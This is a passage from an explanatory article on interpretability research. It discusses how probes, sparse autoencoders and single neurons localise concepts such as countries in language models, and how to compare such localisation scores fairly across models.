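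Gurnee and Tegmark then searched for "space neurons", whose input or output vectors point in nearly the same direction as the fitted formula. Projections of the residual stream onto these vectors tracked the locations of cities and natural landmarks. This is better evidence than the formula alone, because the model learned these vectors by predicting text, while the formula was fitted to coordinates. But only a matching input vector implies that the neuron itself responds to location. Gurnee and Tegmark treat single neurons as a lower bound on what the model represents, because they expect most features to be spread over many neurons.

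Directions also have a weakness, because a single direction can have more than one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a vector that produced four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered a model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated task. A direction that predicts longitude at ordinary strengths could likewise do something else when a researcher amplifies it.

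### Learning a dictionary of features

Probes need labels, so they find only the features that a researcher thinks to look for. An SAE learns its features from activations alone. It rewrites a vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is a feature's activation, which is never negative. In the traditional version, training minimises

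|x − rewritten x|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises inaccurate copies. The second part penalises total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

With this penalty, an SAE can recover Peru from the two-neuron layer, but it can't remove every ambiguity from the activations. Suppose the dictionary has directions for jazz, tennis and the midpoint between them. The SAE can represent Peru's activations of 2 and 2 as jazz at 2 plus tennis at 2, for a total of 4, or as the midpoint feature at 2.8. The midpoint feature gives the lower total, so it becomes the Peru feature, and its AP on the 300 sentences is 1. However, the SAE would also assign the article about the tennis player who loves jazz to the Peru feature, because one feature at 4.2 has a smaller penalty than two at 3, which total 6.

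*Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* found SAE features that follow geographic patterns. A feature might cover a region that matches no country, and a search with one positive set per country would be unlikely to find it.

SAEs are also valuable in the residual stream, which has no neurons to rank. A feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but no comparable operation singles out individual coordinates of the stream. We therefore have little reason to expect one coordinate to represent "Peru".

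However, the dictionary only approximates the model, and the error it always leaves may contain information that the model uses. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger one may split a feature for South America into features for its countries. A feature for Peru may fail to respond to "Lima" because a narrower feature for Lima has absorbed that case. SAEs also need the same control that Wilam used for neurons, an untrained copy of the model, because the usual summary scores often don't show whether an SAE has found anything the model learned.

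### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to reproduce what the feed-forward layers compute. Its features included groups for Dallas, Texas and the answer "Austin".

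Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found matching groups among the ordinary neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage, because researchers had often compared SAE features with the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, which are not strictly neurons. On a grammar test, a circuit (a small set of units that produces a particular behaviour) needed about 100 times as many units to work equally well when it was made of those coordinates instead of neurons.

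Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. For a pair of matched sentences, it computes

score = (a − a′) × slope

Here a is the neuron's activation on one sentence, a′ is its activation on the other, and the slope is how quickly the output changes with the activation. Without a matched sentence, a′ is zero. RelP gets the slope differently. It runs the model normally, then works backwards from the answer, treating the nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers.

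Llama's nonlinear function, SiLU, shows why this helps. It multiplies its input x by a number σ between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2, σ is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The true slope at that point is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP holds σ at 0.88 and gets 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which matches the output. It also fixes the attention weights and the number that rescales the stream before each layer. Where the model multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the slopes, since otherwise each number would get credit for the entire product. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas the researchers used ten for integrated gradients.

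They first tested it on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the difference between the two verbs' scores. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m in the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every unit under test is set to its average activation. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.6 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient. A second score, completeness, measures whether it is necessary, using the same formula but ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

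About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on held-out sentences. SAE features did about equally well, though they kept a small lead when the researchers used integrated gradients. But the neuron count understates the circuit's complexity. When the researchers pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed to keep about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness.

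For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
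| Say a capital | 4 | The word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "State" changed the model's first choice in the way expected from the group's label. Suppressing the two Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron from the "Say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 similar questions. Multiplying its activation by a number between 0 and 2 was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

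The single-neuron result is more convincing, because multipliers from 0 to 2 keep the neuron closer to its normal range and the test covers many states. The results for the six groups are more open to interpretation, because the researchers already knew which steps they hoped to find, they chose the 23 neurons by hand, and the other 234 also had high scores. The neurons are also less specific than their labels suggest. A neuron for words ending in "un" may help to produce "Austin" without encoding the city.

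The list also shows how much max-pooling can miss. Of the 23 neurons, 13 act through negative activations, which subtract the output vector from the residual stream, so a search by AP would probably overlook most of those 13.

### Were neurons clean all along?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons because they had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example of superposition in Inception v1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Superposition would require a later neuron to recombine those pieces into a car, but on a second look, none did. Cammarata blames the model's muddled last layers on flaws in its architecture. After fixing these flaws without changing the model's size or training data, Cammarata could easily interpret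 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures came from a neuron extending its original role. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

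The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. Counting weaker activations adds topics to each neuron, and someone has to decide when two topics count as one. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages could be counted as having one topic or two. That decision matters to a researcher who wants a unit for Peru, because a neuron whose single topic is the Andes would also respond to Chile.

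Older image models also provide evidence against neurons as the right unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, explained the image model AlexNet more completely and clearly than its neurons did. AlexNet dates from 2012, so this result is compatible with Cammarata's claim that newer architectures have cleaner neurons.

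Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supported the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its feed-forward blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the negative examples were random text, which is easy to rule out. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and one of their own examples is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

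A small share of a large model can still be a lot of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A typical prediction therefore involves far more neurons than anyone could read one by one. The circuit of 200 neurons can be smaller because it only has to choose between two forms of a verb.

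Another defence of neurons is based on what they add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

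This finding depends on the J-lens, which the researchers used to read the output vectors. The lens estimates how activations in one layer affect later layers by averaging over many tokens. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some of those tokens contribute very noisy values, so the lens could miss a second concept. Also, if a neuron promotes "John" in response to two unrelated topics, its effect on the answer is easy to understand, but it is still a poor detector of either topic.

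Neurons and SAE features may each be the right unit in different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream has to compress much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 coordinates, or 112 neurons for each coordinate, so their output vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has only one function. If Linsefors is right, an SAE would be better for finding what the stream carries at "France", and neurons would be better for finding which parts of the model put it there.

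Trained methods are also better at detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. A researcher who only needs to detect whether text is about Peru therefore has little reason to use a single neuron.

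Facts are harder to tie to single neurons than concepts are. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A model could output "Paris" by combining a neuron that promotes capitals with one that promotes French places, neither of which stores the fact alone. A thousand such neurons form almost half a million pairs, so a model could hold many more facts than it has neurons without any neuron being polysemantic. If so, it makes sense to look for a Texas neuron, but looking for a single neuron that stores "the capital of Texas is Austin" would usually fail.

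## Can localisation scores be compared across models?

Faisal and Anastasopoulos reported that mGPT's country units encode 23.5% more geographic expertise than BLOOM-560m's. We have to rule out other explanations before concluding that the two models differ in what they know. Both models have 24 layers, but mGPT's residual stream is twice as wide, so mGPT has 442,368 units to BLOOM's 221,184. The top 50 units per layer are therefore 0.54% of a layer in BLOOM and 0.27% in mGPT.

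### What differs besides knowledge

At least five differences between models can change a localisation score:

| Difference | How it can change a score |
|---|---|
| Number of units | With more units, the best one is more likely to score well by luck |
| Layer width | Two sets of fixed size overlap less by chance in a wider layer |
| Tokeniser | A sentence produces more activations in one model than in another |
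| Activation scale | The same added vector can be a large change in one model and a small one in another |
| Training data | A model has few detectors for words in a language it has hardly seen |

Several of these come together in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small language model trained mostly on Tamil. Its developers ran 6,000 passages through an early chat version: 3,000 in Tamil script, 2,000 in English, and 1,000 in Tanglish, which is Tamil in Latin letters, often mixed with English. For each neuron, they took the 20 tokens with the strongest activations. They called the neuron selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of those tokens came from Tamil-script passages. They did the same for three of Google's Gemma 4 models, two of which are shown here:

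| Model | Active neurons | Selective for Tamil script | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agaram 2.5B | 258,041 | 112,978 | 44% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 337,862 | 48,886 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,275,787 | 177,434 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, random weights | 337,920 | 8,352 | 2.5% |

The share of neurons specialised in Tamil is three times as high in Agaram as in the largest Gemma, but the largest Gemma has 57% more Tamil neurons in total. The developers warn that neither number measures knowledge, and Agaram scores at or near chance on tests of factual knowledge.

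The models' tokenisers also differ. Agaram's uses 1.55 tokens per Tamil word and Gemma's uses 2.29, so Tamil script makes up 45% of the tokens in the test passages for Agaram and 54% for Gemma. If a neuron's top 20 tokens were drawn at random, at least 16 would be Tamil about 0.15% of the time in Agaram and 1.5% of the time in Gemma. A neuron is therefore ten times more likely to pass the rule by chance in Gemma, but both rates are far below the observed shares of 44% and 14%, so chance passes don't explain Agaram's higher share. The tokeniser might still contribute in other ways, and the developers don't claim to have separated its effect from those of architecture and training data.

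### What chance gives each model

A model with more units is more likely to contain one that, by luck, seems to detect Peru. The table gives the typical AUROC of the best unit if every unit is useless (with an expected score of 0.5) and independent of the others.

| Useless units | Best AUROC, 100 positives and 300 negatives | Best AUROC, 25 positives and 75 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
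| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

A model with more units gets a higher best score by chance, but with 400 sentences the advantage is small. mGPT has more units than BLOOM, which raises its best chance score by only about 0.005. The number of sentences has a much larger effect, so scores from two studies that used different amounts of text are harder to compare than scores from two models of different sizes in the same study.

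Counting the units above a threshold is riskier. With 100 positive and 300 negative examples, about 0.13% of units unrelated to the concept reach an AUROC of 0.6 by chance. That is about 300 units in BLOOM and 600 in mGPT. A researcher who counted "Peru units" at this threshold could report that mGPT has twice as many, even if neither model had any.

The overlap expected by chance between two sets of units depends on the width of the layer. Two random sets of k units from a layer of N share k²/N units on average. In a layer of 1,024, two sets of 50 share about 2.4 units, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.025. In a layer of 4,096, they share about 0.6, for a similarity of about 0.006. If the units for Peru and Chile had a similarity of 0.03 in both layers, the overlap would be close to chance in the narrow layer and about five times chance in the wide one.

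Taking the same share of every layer solves this. Two random sets that each contain 1% of a layer have a similarity of about 0.005 at any width. But results can depend heavily on the share chosen. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the top 0.5% of units for grammar, accuracy fell by 5.3 points, compared with 1.0 for random units. At 5%, removing the selected units did only 1.2 times as much damage as removing random ones. If one study removed 0.5% of one model's units and another removed 5% of a different model's, the first model would seem to have much more specialised units for this reason alone.

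These calculations assume that a useless unit ranks sentences at random, which is too generous, as Wilam's test on an untrained network showed. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks make similar mistakes, and proposes running each method on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of random copies, then

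p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual 5% standard.

Comparing a trained model with randomly initialised copies can change a conclusion. Linear probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But their results were not statistically distinguishable, at any layer, from those of the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of that information is already available from the words themselves, so a probe can find it even in an untrained model.

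An untrained copy of a model has the same width and tokeniser, so each model in a comparison can have its own untrained copy as a baseline. Another baseline replaces each neuron in a layer with a random mixture of all the neurons in that layer. This preserves the layer's information, so it tests whether the individual neurons are special.

### Do more expert units mean a better model?

In 2020, Suau and colleagues compared unit scores across models and proposed that models with more expert units also perform better in general. They said that a model had "acquired" a concept if its best unit reached an AP of 0.997, or 0.985 for homographs. A model's expertise is the percentage of the 1,641 concepts that it has acquired. They measured expertise in ten models and compared it with the models' published results on GLUE, a collection of language tests, and SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

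On average, expertise explained 83.3% of the variation in the results (r² = 0.833), while model size explained only 40.8%. If this held in general, anyone could estimate how good a model is from its units, without training it further on each test.

The correlation rests on very few models, however. Only five of the ten had published GLUE scores, and only four had SQuAD scores. GPT-2 had neither, so the models that the researchers steered toward birds and football played no part in this result. The five were:

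| Model | Expertise | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.89% | 78.3 |
| DistilBERT | 4.02% | 76.8 |
| BERT-Large | 7.19% | 80.5 |
| XLM | 8.59% | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 12.92% | 88.5 |

For these five models, r² is 0.892. With only five points, two unrelated quantities reach an r² of 0.77 or more about 5% of the time. Leaving out RoBERTa-Large, which is highest on both measures, lowers r² to about 0.72, which could easily arise by chance with four points. The 0.833 is an average of 17 such correlations, but they all involve the same few models, so they aren't independent.

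The researchers also chose the AP thresholds to make r² as large as possible. To check this choice, they split the tests into two groups and found nearly the same thresholds in each. This is good evidence that the thresholds don't depend on particular tests, but it doesn't show that they would work for other models, because the same models appear in both groups.

The number of units doesn't explain the differences between models. BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large have the same number, but RoBERTa-Large acquired almost twice as many concepts. DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT-Base and a lower GLUE score, but more than twice the expertise. This may be because the versions of BERT tested distinguish capital letters and the version of DistilBERT doesn't. A single unit can more easily detect a word if "Smoke" and "smoke" are the same token.

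At most, the study shows that expertise correlated with test results in a handful of models from 2018 and 2019. A better test would fix the thresholds now and predict the ranking of several dozen models that were not used to choose those thresholds.

### Do different models contain the same neurons?

Comparing scores would be easier if each neuron in one model had a counterpart in the other. Researchers could then find the Peru neuron in both models and compare how well each detects Peru. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such counterparts under the most favourable conditions. Their five GPT-2 models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights.

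They ran 100 million tokens through the models and computed the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the others. For each neuron in the first model, they then calculated

excess correlation = average best match − average best match after mixing

A neuron's best match in another model is its highest correlation with any neuron there. Its excess correlation is the average of its best matches across other models, minus the same average when those models' neurons are replaced with random mixtures of them. The subtracted average is the match we should expect if single neurons were nothing special. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8, against 0.2 after mixing, has an excess of 0.6.

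The researchers counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. They acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, but these shares are low for models that differ only in their seeds.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to a single word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron for tokens starting with that letter. Three responded to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. So a neuron for a region can reappear in a new training run, although most neurons don't. If a model has no counterpart to another model's Peru neuron, that is weak evidence that it contains less knowledge about Peru, because the knowledge may be spread differently over its neurons.

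Universal neurons also seem to be functionally important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) and to models with up to 30 billion parameters. They matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by about 60%. Untrained networks produced almost no matches.

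Their result creates the same difficulty as the Tamil neurons. Larger models have more matched neurons, but those neurons make up a smaller share of the total, so a researcher who reports only one of these measures can make scale look good or bad. The prediction is at least precise enough that researchers can correct for it. A large model with a smaller share of matched neurons than a small one may be exactly on the expected curve.

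In one demonstration, the researchers used a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B to identify JavaScript in a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 out of 1. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no match scored 0.09. This compares only two neurons, but it suggests that matching across models could help researchers narrow down many candidate neurons for a concept.

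### An audit of 17 models

Wu and colleagues most directly tested whether findings about a model's internal representations hold when the model or method changes. They examined 17 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They tested four kinds of findings: vectors that steer a model toward a concept, neurons for numbers, neurons for languages, and maps of the world.

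They applied four controls:

1. Select neurons, layers and settings on one part of the data and score them on another.
2. Measure the strength of an intervention relative to the length of the residual stream.
3. Check that a vector for Paris raises the probability of words about Paris over words about Tokyo, that a vector for Tokyo does the opposite, and that random vectors do neither.
4. Compare each score with the score for shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and report a confidence interval.

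The second control deals with activation scale. To steer a model, the researchers averaged the residual stream over sentences about a concept and subtracted the average over neutral sentences. Call the resulting vector d. Many studies simply add a multiple of d to the stream. But among five Qwen3 models, d was between 12% and 27% as long as the stream, so the same multiple was more than twice as strong an intervention in some models as in others. Wu and colleagues instead used

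new stream = old stream + c × |h| × d/|d|

where |h| is the length of the stream and |d| the length of d. With c = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the stream in every model.

With the simpler method, steering seemed to work better as the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Correcting any one of three choices removed that trend: the raw multiples, the fixed layer and strength, or the measure based only on the first token. At a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the share of concepts that passed the third control jumped between 25% and 88% from one model to the next. Choosing the layer and strength on separate concepts kept the share between 71% and 100%.

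That is strong evidence against the original trend, but weak evidence that there is no trend. The corrected effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The researchers got this interval by resampling their 24 concepts while keeping the five models fixed. An ordinary regression on the five models' published averages, which only range from 6.9 to 17.2, gives nearly the same slope but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. Five models are too few to tell whether larger models are easier to steer, and the researchers also describe the test as underpowered.

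#### Single neurons on new data

In one representative model, the best neurons' selectivity fell from about six standard deviations to about two on new data. Several concepts scored lower on new data than made-up concepts did.

A separation of two standard deviations is still respectable. If the activations follow a bell curve, a neuron with that separation ranks a random positive example above a random negative one about 92% of the time. A separation of six is much stronger and would mean almost no errors. If one study reports selectivity on its selection data and another on held-out data, the first study's model will seem to have far more selective neurons.

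Clamping the most selective neuron degraded the text without making it about the concept. Adding a vector worked much better. With a Paris vector at c = 0.2, Llama-3.1-8B continued a story about a woman drinking her morning coffee with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, it just repeated "Parisian". In these tests, neurons that detected a concept well were poor at steering the text towards it. Yona and colleagues did recover facts by activating single neurons, mostly in Qwen2.5-7B, but the two studies don't directly contradict each other because they found their neurons in different ways and tested for different effects.

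#### Which language is localised?

For the language test, the researchers ranked neurons by activation × slope, an estimate of how much each one affects the model's predictions. They ablated the top neurons for Chinese or English and measured how much worse the model predicted each language. Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. From these results, Chinese seems to be localised in these models and English doesn't.

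The researchers then ranked the neurons of nine models by how much more active they were in one language than in the other. With this ranking, Chinese and English each passed in seven of the nine models. They say the asymmetry flips, but by these counts it disappears. Either way, the original conclusion reflected the ranking method as much as the models.

Some of the asymmetry may come from Chinese being easier to disrupt. If removing any important neurons harms Chinese more than English, because the model has learned less Chinese, this would raise the score for the Chinese neurons and lower the score for the English ones by the same amount. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese neurons scored +8.8 and the English neurons scored −4.2, so removing the "English" neurons harmed Chinese more than English. Adding the two scores cancels this bias. The sum is significantly above zero in all 17 models, so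 each model has some neurons that matter more for one language than for the other. It is much less clear that one language is more localised.

The results for numbers depended on the selection rule in a similar way. When the researchers looked for neurons whose activation rises or falls steadily with a number, they found only neurons of that kind. When they used a rule that also allows a peak in the middle, they found that every model has neurons that respond most to numbers near a particular value.

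#### The map in every model

Only the world map appeared consistently in all 17 models. The researchers gave each model the names of 45 cities and fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from the residual stream. On held-out cities, R² was between 0.43 and 0.68, but near zero when they shuffled the coordinates. Wu and colleagues point out that this test involves no intervention and no choice of a single neuron, so it avoids the mistakes that affected the other three tests.

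Even these scores can't be used to rank the models. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, had an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, while Qwen2.5-72B, with 120 times as many parameters, had 0.58 and 0.45. With only 45 cities, different results for a few of them could change the order. Gurnee and Tegmark got 0.91 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, but they fitted their formula to tens of thousands of places, so the higher number isn't evidence of a better map. The shuffled baseline is also easy to beat, since word associations alone could be enough.

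The audit has other limits. Some models were instruction-tuned and others weren't, and the model families don't come in the same sizes, so the audit can't separate the effect of scale from that of family. The researchers used a coarser search for the largest models and ran them at reduced numerical precision, though precision made little difference in a check on Qwen3-32B. The language test had only 44 sentences per language, 12 of them held out. Two vectors that are equally long relative to the stream may still disturb two models by different amounts, because later layers may be more sensitive in one of them.

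### A fair comparison of country units

To test the claim that mGPT's country units are better than BLOOM's, we first need to decide what "better" means. It could mean that the units detect countries more accurately, that neighbouring countries share them more often, or that they contribute more to correct answers about countries. The neighbourhood score measures only the second of these.

The comparison then needs the following:

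1. Use only languages that both models trained on, which excludes Russian, Greek and Korean. Give both models the same sentences, and check that neither tokeniser makes any of them too long to use.
2. Rank one type of unit and keep the same share of each layer. Keeping 1% of the neurons means 41 per layer in BLOOM and 82 in mGPT. Repeat with 0.5% and 2% to see whether the winner changes.
3. Select the units on half of the sentences and compute every score on the other half.
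4. Run the whole procedure on at least 20 untrained copies of each model, with the original tokeniser, and compare each model with its own copies.
5. Repeat with new samples of sentences and with some countries left out, and report how often each model wins.

The fourth step can reverse a result. Here is how, with invented neighbourhood scores:

| | BLOOM-560m | mGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 40.0% | 49.4% |
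| Average of untrained copies | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Difference | 28.0 points | 26.4 points |

mGPT's raw score is 23.5% higher, but BLOOM gained slightly more from training. Untrained copies could differ like this if one tokeniser splits names so that neighbours share a token. "Slovakia" and "Slovenia", for instance, might start with the same token in one model but not in the other.

Chance overlap, by contrast, is unlikely to have affected this claim. It is lower in mGPT's wider layers, but a minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the similarities, so raising them all by about the same amount would not change the tree. Chance overlap would matter if a researcher compared the similarities directly, for example by reporting that Peru and Chile share more units in BLOOM than in mGPT.

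If "better" means that the units contribute to correct answers, the comparison also needs an intervention. We could ask both models which countries border Peru, keep the questions that both answer correctly, and ablate the units found for Peru, removing the same share of units in each model. We would then measure how much more accuracy each model loses than when we remove units for another country, and divide that by its accuracy above guessing. If we add vectors instead, their length should be a fixed fraction of the residual stream's norm, and we should choose the layer and strength using other countries.

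If mGPT does better in all of these comparisons, we could then say that its country units are better than BLOOM-560m's, but not why. The two models differ in size, vocabulary and training text, and there is only one of each. To attribute the result to mGPT's greater width, a researcher would need several pairs of models that differ only in width, each trained from more than one seed. Two runs that differ only in seed could produce different scores, and a difference between models is worth interpreting only if it is at least that large.
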